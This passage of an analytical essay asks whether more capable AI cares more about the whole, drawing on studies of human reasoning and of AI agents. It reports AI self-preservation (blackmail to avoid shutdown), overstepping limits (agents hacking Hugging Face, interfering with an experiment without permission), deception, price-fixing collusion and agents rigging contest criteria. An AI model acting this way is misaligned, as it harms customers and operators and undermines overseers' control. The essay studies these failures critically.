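An AI can serve people whose values change, just as a lawyer can serve a client who changes his mind. It is more worrying if the AI causes the change. Suppose an AI advises the farmers in a valley for ten years and gradually persuades them that they would be happier in the city. By the end it is doing what they want, and they would say in a survey that they were satisfied. It would take someone who hadn't relied on the AI's advice to notice its influence. Joint adaptation therefore needs people and institutions that can form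 opinions independently of the AI, which may become difficult if everyone uses it.

Großmann argues that no general method can prove that an AI will always meet even a fixed target. The problem is an old one in computer science. Suppose an engineer had a program that could determine whether any given controller would ever open a floodgate. She could use it to find out whether any calculation ever finishes, by adding an instruction to open the floodgate at the end of the calculation and running the program on the result. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation, so the engineer's program cannot exist. Großmann cites recent proofs of similar limits for AI, including one that no finite number of tests can generally certify that an AI is aligned when the possible inputs are unlimited.

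Developers cannot avoid the problem just by training an AI well. They have to reward a measurable substitute for what they want, and an AI can do well on the substitute while doing badly at what they actually want. Großmann cites an experiment in which optimising such a substitute more strongly at first improved the results, as measured by a better standard, and then made them worse.

He concedes that these proofs concern the worst case. Developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, many applications don't need perfection, and an engineer can build a controller simple enough to check. The title "neither solvable" is therefore stronger than the argument, which shows only that no guarantee covers every AI in every situation.

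Großmann replies that rare failures add up. If an AI fails once in a million decisions on average, and the failures are independent, it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first million. How much this matters depends on what a failure does. If a gate opens for an hour by mistake, the operators can close it and change the software. But if a single failure permanently ended human control, they would have no chance to learn from it.

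This weakens Großmann's objection to the halt that MIRI wants. The objection is that alignment is an ongoing task that no one can solve once and for all. People who share MIRI's fear of superintelligence could agree with that and still want much better methods before anyone risks building it.

Finally, Großmann claims that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts can form a misaligned whole. For example, two irrigation districts could each have an AI that pumps exactly as much groundwater as its farmers want, and together the AIs could empty the aquifer. Harmful feedback can also arise from a single system. Großmann describes a study of predictive policing, in which software sends more police to areas where they have recorded more crime. The extra police record still more crime, so the software sends even more police. This can happen even if police accurately record crime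 wherever they go.

He also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved badly together, but he concedes that none of them showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One of them noted that the attack was outside its intended task but continued because its assigned task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it"). This agent was plainly not aligned on its own, so the incident has the same limitation as the experiments. It does show, however, that harm can begin during testing, when slow adoption by businesses offers no protection.

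Developers could try to align the whole group of agents, but the problem would return when that group interacted with companies, governments and other groups. Großmann still thinks alignment research is valuable as one form of risk control. He wants society to monitor what AI does after release, hold the people who deploy it responsible and prepare institutions to respond quickly. He warns that waiting for a complete solution would delay these measures.

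### Whether institutions will keep responding to people

One objection is that institutions may be too slow, since laws often take years to pass. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses the problem as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*), where *C*_AI(*t*) is what AI can do at time *t* and *C*_control(*t*) is society's ability to understand, restrain and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than society's control. There is no common scale for measuring the two, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, so the formula can't predict a disaster. The gap may also be dangerous without widening, or widen and still leave a safe margin.

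Institutions could also keep up with AI and gradually serve people less well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because governments and companies depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. A government that relies on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it could rely on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to do so.

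This could happen without any AI rebelling. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that let AI make faster decisions. Young people would stop training for work that AI seemed likely to take over, which would give employers another reason to use AI. Voters might ask the state to protect their wages, but the companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. People might at first become richer while losing their share of economic power. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy.

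This is a serious problem for the patchwork view, since Leibo and colleagues expect groups to compromise partly because they depend on one another. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. A government that relies on human police and soldiers has to worry that they might refuse an order, and replacing them with reliable machines would remove that worry.

Edelman and colleagues share this worry, and compare the possible future to states that live on oil revenue and often neglect their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a well-established democracy before it found large oil reserves, and its government has had reason to serve voters without needing to tax their wages heavily. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government becomes somewhat less dependent on its citizens economically, if people build those institutions beforehand. Norway is only a partial test,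 because it still needs its citizens to work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. People who noticed the loss might interrupt that progress, although Kulveit and colleagues expect the same economic pressures to make this difficult. The paper adds that delegating work to AI doesn't disempower people if they can still replace it and change the arrangement. It is hard to know whether they would keep that ability. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

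### The agreement people would still need

A fair process also needs some agreement beforehand. Großmann finds Gabriel and Keeling's proposal more plausible than a single correct set of values, but he objects that it only moves the problem to deciding which process is fair. Farmers with old water rights may think a fair process respects those rights, while city residents may want every person's vote to count equally. They could use another process to choose between the two, but they would first have to agree on that one.

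In practice, people usually let the courts and legislatures they already have make the final decision. This allows AI and institutions to adapt together without unanimous agreement, but it also benefits whoever those institutions already favour. Rival countries may have no court that both will obey.

The view therefore requires much less than agreement on ultimate values, but people must still agree on a procedure, or at least obey it enough for it to work. Leibo and colleagues accept that pluralist societies often rely on widely held procedural norms and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. Their worry about concentrated power suggests a further rule that no one may become so powerful that others can no longer correct them.

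A prohibition can be hard to establish even when nearly everyone wants it. Leibo and colleagues describe a start-up problem, in which nobody wants to take on the burdens of AI safety first without knowing that others will join. Even the wish to survive may not unite everyone, since some cultures put sacred values above survival. Once an agreement exists, each country can benefit from the others' caution while taking risks of its own. Somebody has to be able to punish a country that does this, and that will be hardest when that country has the most powerful AI.

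## Whether more capable minds care more about the whole

If more capable minds cared more about everyone they affect, people could hand a divided river basin to an AI without first deciding who should give way. Morari argues that understanding a system leads to cooperating with the parts of it that one depends on, and that this cooperation leads to caring about the whole. But a mind can take one of these steps without taking the next. The investment fund's planner understood its river perfectly and still destroyed it, and burglars can cooperate very well with each other without caring about the people they rob.

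Researchers have tested understanding, cooperation and concern in people and AI models, usually testing each quality separately. Capability helps with some of these much more than with others.

### Systems thinking in educated people

A reservoir rises when more water flows in than out, and falls when less does. Many highly educated people have trouble using this fact, though it is about the simplest in systems thinking. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) tested 173 graduate students who were starting a systems thinking course at the MIT Sloan School of Management. They gave the students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each minute of a half hour. All of the students had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

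Nearly all the students could read the graph. When the question was when the most people entered, 96% answered correctly, and 95% knew when the most people left. But only 44% could tell when the store was fullest, and only 31% when it was emptiest. Finding the fullest minute takes no arithmetic. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest where the two lines cross, at minute 13. Yet 29% chose minute 8, when the store was filling fastest, and 17% thought that nobody could tell from the graph.

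Cronin and colleagues then tried to rule out the obvious explanations. Using fewer data points, tables instead of graphs, or a bathtub instead of a store made little or no difference. Motivation didn't help much either. The researchers told undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave an hour-long session once they had every answer right, but on the first attempt only 16% knew when the store was fullest. Nearly a fifth never found the answer, even though the experimenter told them after each attempt that they were wrong.

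In an even simpler test, 10 people entered a store and 5 left every minute. Eighteen of 37 undergraduates failed to work out how many people were inside at each point. Most of the 18 wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

These mistakes follow a pattern that Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic. When 282 MIT students drew how the number of people in a store changed, 54% drew it correctly, and 71% of the wrong drawings had the same shape as the inflow or the net flow. People who use this heuristic expect the carbon dioxide in the air to fall as soon as emissions do, although it keeps rising as long as emissions exceed what natural processes remove. A water manager could similarly believe a wetter year had ended a shortage while farms and cities were still taking out more water than the river brought in.

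There is some dispute about what the test measures. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the problem's format may hide what people understand. Cronin and colleagues tried using tables and plain text instead, and neither helped, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. Questions about particular minutes might still distract people from the overall pattern. The failure itself seems robust, and a later experiment with 400 participants, *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, reproduced it.

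Cronin and colleagues did not compare people by intelligence, so their results don't prove that intelligence is useless for systems thinking. MIT's graduate students did better than Carnegie Mellon undergraduates on the same graph, but only 18 undergraduates took that version, and the groups also differed in age and training. The experiments do show that clever, well-educated people can misjudge a very simple system. An AI could easily do better, since computers are good at adding up flows. That would support the first step of Morari's argument, but not the later ones.

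### Weighing evidence against one's own side

Seeing a whole dispute also requires weighing evidence fairly when it counts against one's own side. Psychologists call the failure to do this myside bias, and intelligence does little to prevent it. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) describes an experiment in which Americans read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Other participants read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the car it actually described, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. Participants of above-median intelligence were just as likely to show the bias as those below the median.

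Bias may explain only part of the gap. Some people may feel it isn't their business what Germany bans, and the experimenters named the Explorer but not the German car. Whatever its cause, the gap was no smaller among more intelligent participants. Stanovich and his colleagues also examined 15 policy positions on which people's circumstances influenced their beliefs, such as smokers' views about second-hand smoke. The more able participants were no less biased on any of them. Most participants in this research were university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, so the relationship between ability and bias might be somewhat stronger among people at large.

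More intelligent people do better when researchers explicitly tell them to set their beliefs aside, as in a logic exercise. They seem more able to reason impartially, but no more likely to do so unprompted. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* likewise reports that students with higher IQs are no less likely to think from an egocentric perspective. Instructing jurors to ignore their own opinions may therefore achieve something that choosing more intelligent jurors would not. If AI resembles people in this respect, its developers or users will have to ask for impartiality instead of expecting it to come with intelligence.

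### Cooperation between people

The best human evidence for the optimistic view comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or cheat. Each earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both cheat than if they both cooperate. A selfish player would cheat in a single game, but may earn more by cooperating if the same two people play repeatedly.

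In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos put people into groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. An earlier version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), reports that the groups began with similar rates of cooperation, which then rose to almost 100% in the more intelligent groups and fell in the less intelligent ones. The effect was strong in games where cheating brought a gain at first and a loss later.

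This large effect supports the claim that capability improves cooperation. But it is weak evidence that more capable players care more about their partners, because cooperating also earned players more in these games. A player who cared nothing about his partner could learn to cooperate by noticing that cheating cost him money. The similar starting rates fit this explanation, since kinder people would presumably have cooperated more from the first round.

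The more able players also had partners of similar ability. In Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues' *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, players learned about each other's intelligence, and this reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less when those partners were less able. Their distrust may have been reasonable, given what happened in the less intelligent groups, but it still led people to cooperate less than they could have.

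Lambrecht and colleagues also tried a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, as when two farm districts must release water on the same day but each prefers a different day. When the players' stakes were not very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best, and coordination broke down. A highly capable AI and ordinary people would be more unevenly matched than any players in these experiments. If the pattern carries over, the AI might cooperate very well with other AIs but be rather impatient with us.

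### AI models that reason before they choose

AI models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare similar models with and without extra reasoning. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University did this with a public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each and decide whether to put them in a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. Each contribution of 100 returns 50 to every player, so the contributor loses 50 while the other three gain 50 each. Everyone ends up with 200 points if all four contribute, but only 100 if nobody does.

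In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran this game 100 times for each model. They also ran a dictator game, in which a model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none and can do nothing in return.

| Model, without and with reasoning | Times it contributed to the pot, out of 100 | Average share given to the partner |
|---|---|---|
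| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 96 and 20 | 50% and 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 100 and 2 | 47% and 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23 and 0 | 49% and 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 99 and 93 | 41% and 32% |

The paired models can differ in ways other than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason step by step before choosing. With fifteen steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut the rate by more than half. These results show that extra reasoning can make a model less cooperative.

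Groups of models that chose selfishly earned less when the game was repeated. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it free-rode on their contributions, but those partners contributed less as the game went on. Total earnings fell as the share of o1 players rose. The more intelligent people in Proto's experiments learned to cooperate as they played, whereas cooperation in the all-o1 groups stayed at about 20%.

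These results are not enough to conclude that reasoning makes AI callous. In a single public goods game, a player gets the most points by keeping them, and a model may have taken that to be the task. At least one chain of reasoning from GPT-4o included a step about ensuring self-interest. No one's welfare depended on the points, either. The dictator game comes closer to measuring concern, since generosity there earns nothing, and all four reasoning models gave less. But they still gave away between 28% and 42%, while a perfectly selfish player would give nothing.

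Li and Shirado suggest that developers' training makes models generous by default, while the techniques behind reasoning models partly descend from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This explanation is speculative, and the models are now old enough that the results are weak evidence about today's systems. The comparison still weakens the general claim, because if thinking clearly led to concern for the whole, more reasoning should have produced more concern. Claude's small drop in the public goods game suggests that the effect depends heavily on how a company trains its model.

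### Groups of AI agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of much newer models. In one, researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite a piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first, and they could not all succeed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

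With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. In most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the episode never ended. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised, repaired the damage and asked a human to step in.

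Taken alone, the final outcome is impressive evidence that more capable models behave better, but the conduct that led to it improved much less. All the models, including Mythos 5, quickly assumed that the others were hindering them on purpose and responded with sabotage. Models in the Mythos class often won by force before they made peace. Anthropic therefore concludes that the ability to resolve such conflicts is "not strictly better" in these models, and adds that a model that is better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner. On a real river, a farmer could lose a crop during the fighting, and a later apology would do little to make up for it.

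The truces could also be unfair to the people the agents worked for. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the software performed best. One agent, which was working in the programming language Rust, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result willingly and abandoned what their users had asked for. If three water districts each had an AI like this, the AIs might agree, without consulting the districts, to divide the river by a rule that one AI had proposed because it would win.

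Another test measured whether agents could combine what they knew. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, but the facts each held privately together pointed to the right one. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The weaker groups failed because agents kept their private facts to themselves or gave in to the apparent consensus, not because the problem was too hard, since a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

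Anthropic says that performance on this test rises with model intelligence, which supports the idea that capability helps a group see the whole. The evidence for a steady rise is weaker than Anthropic's claim suggests, because most of the improvement came with one model, Mythos 5, which may differ from the others in its training as well as its capability. A group can also pool facts without caring about anyone outside it, as a cartel does.

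In another experiment, Anthropic's agents formed something like a cartel. Between three and eight of them sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The agents cooperated very well with each other at the expense of their customers, whose loss was an externality to the sellers.

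In other settings the agents could not even protect their own interests. Researchers asked them to manage jobs for a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. Each agent gained by sending more requests, but together they sent so many that the system became nearly useless. The same mechanism causes overfishing. In one run the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, though the exact figures mean little because they come from a single run.

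AI agents may be especially prone to this because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In one project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on one strategy and then cheated at the same moment, which ruined their scores. When people face a shortage, a few usually hold back, if only because they haven't noticed it yet.

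Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents write a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents got in each other's way, and much of their work never made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided these problems by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5, which was newer but not from the Mythos class, both shared its work and got most of it accepted, though the games were bad in every case. If coordination followed from capability, the Mythos model should have done best. Anthropic concluded that "coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", nor from aligning each agent individually.

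Anthropic owns all of these models, designed the tests and judged the results, and it has a commercial reason to make its newest models look good. It published many unflattering results, which makes the report more believable, but outside researchers would need to repeat the experiments with other companies' models before anyone could treat the 98% as a general fact about capable AI.

### Capability or training

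Newer models usually differ from older ones in both capability and training, so we cannot tell from Anthropic's comparisons which produced the truces. A better test is to change the training of a single model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier tests found that the company's models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

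The researchers mainly used fictional scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. When they trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for declining, and the rate fell to about 3%.

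Examples of a different kind worked just as well with far less text. In these, a person faced a moral dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice based on Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on text about that document and on stories about admirable AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

This is strong evidence that training can greatly improve conduct without any rise in general capability. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this misbehaviour than the smaller Sonnet 4. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but this result is the opposite of what we would expect if capability brought good conduct. The researchers attribute the original problem mainly to Anthropic having trained the models to behave well in conversations but hardly at all in tasks where they act on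 their own.

Someone like Morari could reply that reasons worked better than examples, so the models improved by understanding why some acts are wrong. This reply has some merit, because a model too simple to follow an ethical argument presumably couldn't learn from one, and capability may well make this kind of teaching more effective. But Anthropic chose the reasons, and a company with worse values could presumably teach worse ones. The results therefore fit Fox and Shulman's advice to design for benevolence better than the hope that benevolence will appear unaided.

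Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's smaller classes of model, and they acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence of how the methods hold up as models become more capable. Good results on a test can also mislead. After Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, the model almost stopped blackmailing people, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

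Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models from six developers for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and found new failures. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, deliberately searched for scenarios that would go wrong and ran each only 20 times per model, so the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use or which company's models are best. They do show that the better scores on the old blackmail tests did not mean the problem was solved.

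Some of these failures look like concern for others. In one simulation, an AI working on a research project had objected that an experiment might harm the welfare of another AI model. Many models then interfered with the experiment without permission. Most told the team what they had done, though a few runs involved deception. In another simulation, a company founder was misleading his investors, and some models helped him while others secretly warned the investors. An AI that secretly works against its operators is still misaligned, even though a reader may well sympathise with the warning. More concern for the whole would make AI safer only if people could also trust the AI to know when to act on it.

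### Failures without a purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that an AI has fairly stable aims, whether good or bad. It may not. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often models fail consistently, as if pursuing a wrong goal, and how often they fail at random. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose an operator wants a floodgate opened 50 centimetres. One AI always opens it 60. Another opens it 40 half the time and 60 the other half. Both are always off by 10, so each has an average squared error of 100. The first AI's error is all bias, because it makes the same mistake every time. The second AI's error is all variance, because its average is right. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, which gives 0 for the first AI and 1 for the second.

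They tested Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were less consistent with one another than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. The fact that harder problems take longer is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

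Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest ones, the errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. So greater capability made the models better without reliably making them more coherent. (This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that its agents often made identical choices. A model can pick the same name for a project every time and still lose its way differently in each long task.)

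These results are a problem for both sides. An AI whose behaviour on hard problems varies from one attempt to the next can't be relied on to care about the whole, even if it usually seems to. It also doesn't closely resemble Bostrom's sand-counter, which pursues one goal with perfect consistency. Hägele and colleagues expect failures to look more like industrial accidents than plots. Averaging 10 attempts reduces the variance of such errors to about a tenth. That works for a forecast of the snowmelt, but not for an action such as opening a floodgate, which can't be repeated and averaged.

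Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, and only on tasks with clear targets, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. They warn that the results could differ when developers specify the goal badly. As models became more capable, their random errors and their failures to learn the training goal could both shrink towards zero, and most of the harm would then come from the difference between that goal and what people really wanted. The river fund's planner is the extreme case, because it makes no mistakes by the fund's standard.

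## Whether more capable systems remove tradeoffs between people

The fund's planner destroys the river because its goal leaves out the towns. A much more capable planner might find a way to make the fund rich and keep the towns supplied, without a tradeoff between them. But Daniel Schmachtenberger, who studies catastrophic risks, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), a conversation with the podcast host Nate Hagens, that the more power people have to reach a narrow goal, the more they harm whatever the goal leaves out.

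### Narrow goals and what they leave out

Schmachtenberger's example is an agency that fights world hunger. Its funders judge it by how many people it feeds, and its budget and its managers' jobs depend on that number. Fertilisers and pesticides raise the number. They also damage the topsoil, create dead zones in the ocean and kill pollinators, but nobody judges the agency on that damage. A manager who uses less pesticide to protect the bees will feed fewer people this year and may be replaced by someone less careful. This can happen even when no manager is greedy or cruel. Governments create specialised agencies because no single body can look after everything, and each agency then neglects what lies outside its job.

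He defines intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve goals, and thinks it is easier to work out how to reach a goal than how to reach it without harming anything else. Competition makes restraint harder. In one of his examples, a people who revere the buffalo refuse to yoke and whip oxen. Their neighbours plough with oxen, harvest more food, grow in number and eventually win any conflict between them. Before industrialisation, people who damaged their environment could ruin only their own region, but now they can damage the whole biosphere.

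Hagens also cites the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper to use, so people use more of it. He says that energy efficiency has improved by 36% since 1990 while energy use has risen by 63%. If so, people now get about 2.2 times as much heating, transport and other services from energy as they did then. These figures are weak evidence that efficiency caused the rise in energy use, since population and incomes also grew, and people might have used even more energy with 1990's machines.

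Schmachtenberger is right about agencies like the one he describes, but his conclusion is too general. An agency that ignores the soil will choose whichever method feeds the most people, which need not be the most destructive one. If someone breeds a crop that yields more and needs no pesticide, the agency will switch to it, and the bees will benefit even though nobody intended it. Harm grows with capability when an organisation can use up something it neglects to get more of what it is judged on, as the agency can use up topsoil to grow more grain this year. This is common, because people tend to overuse whatever is free to them.

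Schmachtenberger calls himself a techno-optimist, but his optimism depends on people no longer building technology for narrow goals. For instance, a social network without advertisers could have aimed to help its users develop rather than to keep them online.

An experiment with AI agents comes close to testing his argument. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with "AI organizations", teams of agents with different roles and a common goal. The single agent and the team used the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents acted as business consultants on problems based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The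 researchers scored each result from 0 to 1 for business value and for ethics. In the consulting tasks, ethics meant keeping to the principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

On average, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while a team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. According to Shen and colleagues, the team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It also planned how to minimise attention from regulators.

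The teams went wrong in much the same way as the hunger agency. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering how the whole plan would affect borrowers. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. These results support Großmann's claim that aligned parts can form a misaligned whole better than the experiments he cites do, because here the same model usually behaved well when it worked alone.

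Single agents refused more tasks than teams did, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the consulting tasks and almost disappeared on the sepsis task, but it stayed as large as before on the news task. The teams' business advantage in consulting also fell, from 0.55 to 0.06. The newer teams gave up most of the extra profit along with the misconduct, as Anthropic would have wanted. They had not found a way to make the same profit without hurting anyone, so the tradeoff remained.

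The experiment doesn't show how often business and ethics conflict in practice, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which they do. They also found no general gap in the two OpenAI models they tested, one of which scored poorly on ethics with or without a team. All of these models are now old. The teams' wider search also helped on the loan and sepsis tasks, where some teams found solutions that were highly ethical and did moderately well on the business goal. A bank would have chosen one of these only if it considered more than profit.

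### Ignorance, scarcity and conflicting values

Whether a more capable AI can remove a tradeoff depends on why people face it. Sometimes the cause is ignorance. The hunger agency may be ruining the soil only because it doesn't know that a different crop rotation would feed just as many people without damaging the soil. A planner that discovers this rotation ends the conflict between food and soil without making anyone worse off. More capable systems are very good at finding such solutions, and many disputes that look like conflicts of interest probably come partly from ignorance.

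A capable AI could make many scarce things plentiful. Cheap desalination, for example, would do more for California's water users than negotiation. But the supply of some goods is fixed. Only one country can be the most powerful, and only a tenth of students can be in the top tenth. Doubling everyone's income leaves their ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help people who want to be richer than their neighbours. An AI might persuade them to care less about rank, but then it would be changing what they want, which is a good reason to worry about who controls it.

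People can also disagree about values. Suppose one community considers a river sacred and wants no dam on it, while another wants the electricity. If an AI can supply the electricity from solar panels instead, the quarrel ends, because the second community only wanted the electricity. But some farmers think a century-old promise of water must be kept whatever happens, and some city residents think present need matters more. Extra water would give them less to fight over, but it wouldn't settle who is right.

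Greater capability can even create conflicts of this kind. Nobody had to decide whether parents may choose their children's genes until scientists learned to edit them.

### Better options and who benefits

Removing ignorance gives people better options, but somebody still has to choose among them. Imagine that a planner serves two groups of equal size, and that we can measure each group's welfare with a number. The old planner knows two plans. A better planner finds two more:

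| | Equal plan | Unequal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | (10, 10), total 20 | (18, 6), total 24 |
| Better planner | (13, 13), total 26 | (24, 8), total 32 |

Each new plan is better for both groups than the old plan above it, so the tradeoff frontier has moved outwards. But a group can still end up worse off. Suppose the groups had settled on (10, 10), and the people in charge tell the better planner to maximise total welfare. It chooses (24, 8), so Group 2 drops from 10 to 8, even though the planner could have chosen a plan that gave it 13.

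The fault lies in the instruction, because a planner told to maximise the total would have chosen (18, 6) even with the old options. If the groups had started there, the move to (24, 8) would have helped both. Still, with the better planner, choosing the equal plan means giving up 6 units of total welfare instead of 4, so people who care mainly about the total have a stronger reason to reject it. A planner told to do its best for the worse-off group would choose (13, 13). Greater intelligence would make a planner better at carrying out either instruction, but it would not correct the instruction itself.

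*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to have AI design economic policy, shows the same pattern. It simulated a small economy whose workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. An AI planner set income tax rates for each of ten years and shared out the revenue equally. The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error, and high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

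The researchers set the planner's goal as either the workers' average welfare, with more weight on those who earned less, or equality multiplied by total production. With four workers, the AI planner did about 8% better on the first goal and 12% better on the second than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With ten workers, it did about 2% better on the first and 9% better on the second.

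Some of this improvement came from better knowledge of how workers affect each other. The formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led that builder to buy less wood and stone, so the poorer workers who sold these earned less. The AI planner could take this effect into account.

But the planner did not remove the tradeoff between equality and production. Having no taxes always gave the highest production and the lowest equality. In the economy with four workers, the most skilled worker gave up 46% more to the others under the AI's taxes than under the alternatives, and presumably would have voted against those taxes. Someone also had to choose a goal before the AI could find the best tax. The Saez formula always beat a simplified version of US federal income tax on the first goal, but often lost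 to it on the second.

Zheng and colleagues warned that their results were not meant for the real world. In *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review of this kind of research, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues point out that the AI set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes. Few governments would consider such rates.

Later projects used language models as planners. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the model's taxes raised simulated social welfare 93% above the level under US taxes, but an adjusted version of Saez's approach raised it by 114%. The model set lower rates, which kept people working but redistributed less. *TaxAgent* (2025) claims that its planner beat Saez and increased equality "without substantially compromising productivity", which suggests a small loss of productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)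 concludes that which policy ranks highest in the original work depends on the chosen measure of social welfare.

### Combining everyone's preferences

Instead of choosing a goal, people could ask an AI to combine everyone's preferences and act on the result. Even if it knew those preferences perfectly, it could run into trouble. Suppose that in a dry year somebody has to lose water, and three groups of equal size rank the options like this:

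- Group 1 would rather cut the farms than the cities, and the cities than the fishery.
- Group 2 would rather cut the cities than the fishery, and the fishery than the farms.
- Group 3 would rather cut the fishery than the farms, and the farms than the cities.

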